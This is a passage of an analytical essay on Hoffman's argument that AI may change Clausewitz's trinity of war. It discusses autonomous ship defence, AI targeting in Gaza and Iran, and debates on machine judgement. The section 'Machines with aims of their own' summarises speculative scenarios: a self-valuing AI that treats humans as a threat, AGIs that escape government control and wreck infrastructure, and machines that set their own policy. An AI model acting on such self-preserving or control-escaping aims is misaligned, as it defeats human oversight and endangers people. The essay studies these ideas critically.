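In discussing political control, Hoffman takes the word "hyperwar" from Husain and John Allen, a retired Marine general. Others had used the term before, but Husain and Allen redefined it in July 2017 to mean conflict driven by AI and waged by machines. Soldiers often describe fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. Husain told C4ISRNET that AI would shorten this cycle until it became "almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most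 places". He and Allen call the result "the minimization of human decision-making" in most processes of waging war.

Hoffman reasons that if cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles leave leaders no time to decide, they will have to settle in advance who or what may respond, and in which circumstances. Authority then passes down to lower levels and to machines, and political direction weakens. (He somewhat spoils the point, in both 2017 and 2018, by describing missiles and vehicles that move faster than light. He presumably meant sound.)

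In Husain's version of hyperwar, commanders would still supply the intent, and people would still choose whether to start hostilities. He warned that giving up too much human control too soon would compromise safety, while keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. Hoffman likewise told his West Point audience not to expect governments to let an algorithm decide whether to go to war. It remains unclear how much control governments would keep once a war has begun, or in the minutes before it does.

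### The ship and the swarm

Hoffman's 2018 review of *Army of None* describes the commander of a ship whose defenses have an operator "on the loop", meaning the system can fire without approval while a person watches and can intervene. An operator "in the loop" would have to approve each shot. Hoffman argues that on-the-loop supervision is only nominal against a swarm, because the operator can't react fast enough to save the crew.

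Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that thirty drones approach a ship at 50 meters per second and the ship detects them five kilometers away. The crew has 100 seconds, or a little over three seconds per drone, to identify each object and stop it. An operator who pauses to examine one drone loses the time needed for several others. Realistically, the crew can either let the software fire or switch it off and accept the hits.

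People can still keep control when software fires the weapon, by delegating the decision within limits. The government can decide beforehand when a captain may activate the system, and the captain can decide whether the surrounding traffic makes that safe. If the software then fires only at the kinds of object they had in mind, it carries out a decision that people made when they had time to think. People lose control if the software fires outside those limits and nobody can stop it, or if nobody understood the limits. An airliner that strays into the area would be a hard case, because the software might follow its settings exactly and still do something that everyone responsible would have forbidden.

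Delegation in war is old. Captains in the age of sail carried written orders and could not consult their governments for months, yet their wars still served policy. But a captain could recognize a situation that his orders had not foreseen, and it is much less certain that defensive software can.

Political control also depends heavily on what the government delegates. A system that only shoots down incoming drones commits the government to very little, but one that can also strike the place they came from might begin a wider war before any minister had heard of the attack. Hoffman's table mentions defensive systems "displacing human decisions to initiate warfare", and a system that can strike back is the version of his example that should worry a government most.

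American policy already allows for his ship. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack are also exempt from the directive's special senior review. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight. Whether such a ban would cover the ship depends on whether having an operator who can't react in time counts as oversight. Hoffman asked at West Point whether the "man on the loop" was only "a nice ethical artifact" that would prove fatal in future contests.

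### Control of targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The best-documented wartime uses of AI do not fit Hoffman's explanation very well. According to Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, officers in Gaza spent just twenty seconds checking a person whom Lavender had suggested as a target, though no incoming missile forced them to hurry. They attribute the short checks to excessive trust in the software and to pressure to hit back fast and hard after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. On their account, public anger helped to weaken human control. A reader would not expect this from Hoffman's remarks about a disengaged public, but would from his larger point that the tendencies act on one another.

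In Iran, too, the United States and Israel chose the pace of the opening attack. The main American system, Palantir's Maven, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that work that used to take hours or days took seconds with AI. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that people had very little time to review targets and that meaningful human control was becoming harder to ensure. Because the software could propose targets faster than people could check them, control weakened much as Hoffman feared, but the governments involved could have slowed down.

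The closest case to a weapon acting alone comes from Ukraine. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that in June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The machines may have selected their victims, but people had set up the test, so by the distinction drawn above this was delegated control unless the machines exceeded the test's limits.

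De Roucy-Rochegonde also identifies a threat to political direction that Hoffman did not discuss. In March 2026 the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a risk to its national security supply chain, after a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models. She argues that a private firm had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. "Veto" seems too strong, since the Washington Institute describes Anthropic's model as part of Maven during the Iran campaign. But a government that depends on a supplier's consent has less control over its own means of war, even when events move slowly.

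None of these cases shows a machine taking over the decision to go to war. In Iran, the political difficulty was that the war continued even though, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein attributed this to leaders confusing the speed and scale of the strikes with victory.

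## Whether machine judgement is a new element of war

The software used against Iran made the strikes faster, but people still had to judge whether the strikes were achieving anything. Hoffman's boldest claim about AI is that machines may one day supply some of that judgement, and that war would then have an element missing from Clausewitz's account. In the abstract of *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), he predicts that AI will bring a new source of rationalism into war and so alter the relationship within the trinity. He adds that decades from now, this source of calculation and genius "may well deserve recognition as a new element in war".

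The prediction about relationships repeats what Hoffman argued in 2017. The remark about a new element is much more tentative, but it goes further, because a new element would add to the list of tendencies as well as change their proportions. It depends on machines being able to supply judgement, and on a new source of judgement being a new element rather than more of an old one.

The wording also joins reason and genius, which Clausewitz kept apart, tying reason to policy and genius to chance. Hoffman himself had contrasted the two in 2017, when he suggested in the table at the end of his paper that technology might make more rational decisions with less human genius.

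### Cyber d'oeil and System 3

A commander with *coup d'oeil* might see, through smoke and from a few contradictory reports, that the enemy's left wing is about to give way. Clausewitz thought this kind of knowledge took a talent for judgement and that no set of formulas could produce it. Hoffman told his West Point audience in 2018 that Clausewitz "may be proven wrong over time".

Hoffman gives his reasons in the 2017 paper. Clausewitz valued combat experience above a commander's other attributes, but he accepted that someone without it could gain talent through reflection, study and thought. If study can replace experience, a program trained on records of more battles than any officer could read about might gain similar talent. Hoffman asks whether deep learning can replace combat experience, but doesn't answer. He is more confident that AI will help armies learn, because software can take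 in the results of each engagement and spread them faster than people do.

Hoffman calls the machine's contribution "cyber d'oeil", and he wavers about how much it would take over from a commander's intuitive grasp, or *coup d'oeil*. In the 2017 paper, he writes that AI will augment this grasp and rarely displace it entirely, but in the next sentence he writes that cyber d'oeil will replace human *coup d'oeil* "or at least" augment it. By 2018 he said only that cyber d'oeil could augment *coup d'oeil*.

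In the 2018 talk he also proposed a "System 3". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes System 1, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Hoffman's System 3 is a team of human and machine that gets the most out of both. He did not explain how it would work, but a commander might, for example, feel that the moment to attack has come and have software test the idea before the moment passes. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College describe a suitable calculation, which is working out how much time and fuel an infantry brigade needs to get from an airfield to its objective through difficult terrain. A talented planner needs several hours to do this, and they expect the right software to take seconds.

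That would be very useful, but it is arithmetic, and Hoffman says the human genius of war lies in recognizing when to break the rules built into a program. His first premise holds only if machines can recognize this too.

### Arguments that machines cannot judge

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argued that machines cannot make command decisions well and that more data or computing power will not help. They criticised "military AI optimists" and evidently counted Hoffman as one. They cited his 2017 paper four times, for its pages on chess and Go programs, human-machine teaming and cyber d'oeil. The label fits him only in part, since he also expected people to keep directing the fight.

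Hunter and Bowen argue that machine learning and command rely on different kinds of inference. Machine learning is inductive, predicting from earlier observations. Command requires abduction, which means forming an explanation that would make sense of something unknown. Suppose a retreating army leaves a bridge standing. A program that had processed a thousand retreats might report that armies in a hurry often leave bridges intact. A good commander would also consider whether this enemy had mined the bridge or wanted it for a counterattack, and would look for a way to find out. In Hunter and Bowen's view, induction can't be converted into abduction, so improving a program's induction doesn't bring it any closer to abduction.

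Their notes cite cases that challenge the optimists' view. In 2020 an AI beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight, but a simpler threat fooled the program after it had adapted to complex ones. In 2023 a person beat a leading Go program, years after such programs had seemed unbeatable.

However, Hunter and Bowen infer what a program can do from how it learned, which leaves a gap in their argument. Mathematical proof is deductive, yet general-purpose models that learned from examples now do mathematical research. Training by induction therefore doesn't confine a program to inductive answers, and Hunter and Bowen give no good reason why abduction should be the exception. In a note citing a former insider, they add that general AI exists only in science fiction and that no known research program could lead to it, a claim that has dated badly.

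Their case survives in a narrower form, because nobody has shown that AI judges well in the conditions a commander faces. A commander has little evidence, faces an enemy who is arranging that evidence to mislead, and usually can't check a plan before relying on it the way a mathematician can check a proof. Language models now draft courses of action for military planners, but according to *WARBENCH* (2026), researchers mostly grade such systems on tactical success. A program rewarded for enemy casualties or captured ground may repeat the old errors of attrition.

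Simulated crises are more relevant to machine judgement, because a player has to work out what the opponent intends. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes studies in which language models played the leaders of opposing states. Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), reported that frontier models show sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises. This is some evidence that machines can reason about an adversary, though a simulation can't show how well they would do it with real intelligence reports.

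Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, reached Hoffman's view of *coup d'oeil* without citing him. The essay's main example is AlphaZero, a program that combined familiar chess ideas in ways no one had thought of and helped leading players improve. A strategist who built an AI around a wargame might get equally surprising suggestions. AlphaZero is also evidence against Barry and Wilcox's claim that generative AI will by design inhibit novel recommendations. It was a different kind of program, but it too learned from data, and its main attraction was the novelty of its play.

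Alloui-Cros nevertheless concluded that war's nature would not change, because AI is a tool and the most critical choices will always remain in human hands. Part of the support for this was a pair of technical limits, and neither has held up:

- AI does what people tell it to do, so an enemy who learns its rules can predict it. That describes hand-written software. The makers of current models do not write out their behavior rule by rule and often can't explain it afterwards, so unpredictability is now at least as great a worry.
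- A more flexible AI must be worse at each individual task. Alloui-Cros drew this from Alan Turing and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, but Lucas was writing about what a formal system can prove, not about the error rates of trained programs. General-purpose models have since become both broader and more accurate.

A third piece of evidence is now dated, which matters for System 3. Alloui-Cros recalled a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with chess programs beat grandmasters who also had them, apparently because the amateurs worked better with their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Hoffman still predicts that human-machine teams will outperform individuals. He is probably right, but it is harder to say whether the teams will outperform machines alone. War is much less orderly than chess, so people may keep their advantage for longer,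 perhaps permanently.

The claim that critical choices stay human is easier to defend, because it is mainly about authority. A government can reserve a decision for a person even if a machine would judge better. Much current work assumes this. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), for example, treats language models as aids that leave control and accountability with people. But a person can make the final choice while exercising very little judgement, as when officers in Gaza reportedly approved targets after twenty seconds.

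Gerras and Hill (2025) take the opposite view to Hunter and Bowen, arguing that military AI will soon make better decisions than even the most experienced commanders and that the era of human intuition is ending. On present evidence, Hoffman's position between them is the most defensible. Machines can already do some of what judgement requires, such as finding options that people would have missed, but no one has shown that they can do all of it in war.

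### A new source or a new element

Even if machines do become that good, Hoffman's second premise would still face an objection from his own reading of Clausewitz. He insists that the trinity consists of tendencies, not of the people, army and government, so one tendency can have many sources. Soldiers' hatred and civilians' hatred, for example, are part of the same element. By the same rule, a machine that calculates would be another source of reason, and one that improvised brilliantly would be another source of the creativity that Clausewitz put beside chance.

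AI might be like a far more capable version of the general staffs that European armies built up in the nineteenth century. Staff officers spent years on railway timetables and war plans. The staffs were a large new source of calculation and changed how governments went to war, but nobody needed a fourth tendency to describe them.

Some writers think the actors (the people, army and government) deserve more weight than Hoffman gives them. The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, contrasts Hew Strachan, who calls them elements of the "state, not of war", with Echevarria, who thinks it equally wrong to ignore them. An article in Military Strategy Magazine also criticises scholars for setting them aside. If the actors do deserve more weight, AI could be very important as a new one. Hoffman described something similar in his West Point talk, when he worried that civilian leaders might prefer their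 "algorithm assistant" to their generals' advice. That would shift influence within the state, but it would still be a contest over who does the reasoning.

To defend the 2019 claim, Hoffman would need to find an influence on war that comes from machines and isn't passion, chance or reason. The best candidate is probably the pursuit of a measurable score for its own sake, which is the danger *WARBENCH* raises. Software that maximized enemy casualties would not be driven by anger or, in any useful sense, by policy. But people have pursued such scores without computers, as when American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy bodies as a measure of progress. Critics have usually treated this as bad strategy, meaning a failure of reason.

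It is also unclear whether the new source would be especially rational. Payne has reported that prospect theory emerges in large language models. This psychological theory describes how people depart from strict calculation under risk, for instance by weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The models may have learned these habits from human writing.

### Machines with aims of their own

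So far the machines have been working for someone. Hoffman's claim looks stronger if they have aims of their own, though the case is speculative. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, wrote in reply to Alloui-Cros and accepted that existing AI leaves war's nature alone. The article asks instead about an AI that is both conscious and far more intelligent than people, and takes the trinity one part at a time:

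- Passion might survive, because a machine that valued itself very highly could come to regard any human activity as a threat. Compagnoni calls this "AI-fear".
- Chance would shrink. Perfect knowledge is impossible, but such a machine would suffer no friction compared with humans.
- Policy would weaken most if people commanded a superintelligence that was *not* conscious. Each side would expect a relentless attack and prepare a relentless defense, leaving policy little to do once the fighting began.

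Clausewitz mocked the idea of "war by algebra", in which the two sides compare figures instead of fighting, because he thought passion ruled it out. Compagnoni imagines AI commanders who settle a war this way and then each destroy their own forces to match the agreed result. Compagnoni concludes that a conflict among such machines would be an "AGI-war" with its own nature (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's). Human wars would continue, but their nature could change if such a machine took part.

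Two steps in this argument are doubtful. The first is Compagnoni's claim that violence by an AI without freely chosen purposes is an unnatural disaster and not a war. If a machine bargained, made threats and adapted to resistance, its opponents would in practice be in a struggle of wills, whether or not it was conscious. The second is the prediction about chance, which works only against weaker opponents. Two superintelligences would each face an enemy able to adapt in unexpected ways, and Murray thought computing power can't abolish uncertainty because enemies can adapt like this.

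*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) argues that the important threshold is human comprehension. Zweibelson thinks the belief that war's nature is fixed makes sense while humans control their tools, but becomes unstable once those tools form ideas of war that their designers can't understand. In the essay's opening scenario, set in 2030, an American and a Chinese AGI invisibly destroy each other within hours. They have orders not to harm people, but they wreck the technology that civilization depends on, and neither country is sure who won.

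The scenario is frightening, but it doesn't obviously add an element to war. Each machine is defending a state that gave it the task or let it take over. The governments lose control, which damages political direction. If a machine had aims that no government gave it, it would in effect be making its own policy. In both cases human policy would be lost or replaced, and Hoffman himself made human policy a condition of war's remaining what it is. This would be a different and larger change than the one he predicted in 2019.

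Milevski's *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test* (2026) leaves the possibility open. Milevski treats the trinity as a standard by which a good theory of war, or a good war plan, takes account of hostility, chance and policy together. Russia's plan for invading Ukraine in 2022 failed because it ignored Ukrainian hostility and left no room for accidents. Milevski thinks almost no foreseeable development could make this standard obsolete. The one possible exception, "however plausible or implausible", is AI that can do strategy, because its intelligence might be truly alien.

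Milevski cites Hoffman only for the idea that a strategy is a theory of how to succeed, so the citation does not endorse the 2019 claim. Milevski's exception depends on machines being alien as well as skilled. Models that reason through a simulated nuclear crisis have some of the skill, but if they share human attitudes to risk, as Payne's work suggests, they are less alien than the exception seems to require.

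### Officers' judgement and the five-element model

By February 2026 Hoffman was worried about what AI might do to the human half of System 3. In his essay on critical thinking, he warned that students who rely on generative AI may become officers with "flabby thinking", and so be less able to challenge what the software produces. He cited a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University study that found chatbots may reduce critical thinking, and a limited MIT study with similar results.

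He rightly called this research inconclusive. The Microsoft work was a survey of 319 knowledge workers, not a test of officers. As Barry and Wilcox summarize it, people who used generative AI put less of their effort into gathering information and solving problems, and more into checking and fitting together what it produced. Checking also takes thought, so the survey doesn't show that their thinking got worse overall. But the shift toward checking makes the worry reasonable, because it is hard to check an answer to a kind of problem one has never had to solve.

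In the same essay, Hoffman is optimistic about well-prepared staffs. He expects AI to warn commanders when an assumption is no longer true, and to argue against a plan when junior officers are too deferential to do so. He thinks people will become more valuable, because the human brain handles purpose, leadership and empathy better than AI does. He writes that the human commander "should remain the dominant partner".

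That is more a recommendation than a forecast, and it could fail even if no machine becomes exceptionally capable. Barry and Wilcox use the term "minotaur drift" for the way tired or hurried people hand authority to software that was supposed to advise them. If officers' judgement also weakens from lack of practice, machines will make a larger share of the decisions even if they don't improve. Machine judgement could then matter a great deal in war because human judgement had declined, which differs from the route Hoffman imagined in 2019.

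In *The Pentagonian Test* (June 2026), Hoffman adds technology and economics, but not machine judgement, to Clausewitz's trinity of passion, chance and reason. This modifies an earlier argument by the strategist Michael Handel and makes five "magnets" instead of three. Hoffman complains that Clausewitz built the trinity entirely from moral and psychological forces, and even used wrestling to show that fighting doesn't require weapons. He considers a theory that leaves out money, production and technology as useless as one that leaves out passion or policy.

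This is a criticism of Clausewitz's theory, and it doesn't by itself imply that war has changed. If economics belongs in the theory now, it already belonged there when *On War* was published in 1832. Armies needed money and weapons long before Clausewitz was born, and the first entry in Hoffman's own table of military revolutions, from the seventeenth century, is about taxes and banking.

Hoffman also argues that social and political forces mattered more in Clausewitz's time because large-scale industry had not yet arrived and most military technology was static. That could mean that war has since changed, with technology becoming an essential part of it only later. But this is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Clausewitz overlooked something, because a theorist can't be blamed for omitting what had not yet become important.

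On either reading, the five-element model gives little support to the 2019 claim. In the model, technology is part of the physical means of war, alongside production and finance, so an AI would presumably belong there too, as a tank or a radio does. That is close to Alloui-Cros's view of AI as a tool. It also raises the question of whether the extra magnet is needed, since in 2017 Hoffman had worked out the effects of autonomous weapons in some detail by asking only what they would do to passion, chance and reason.
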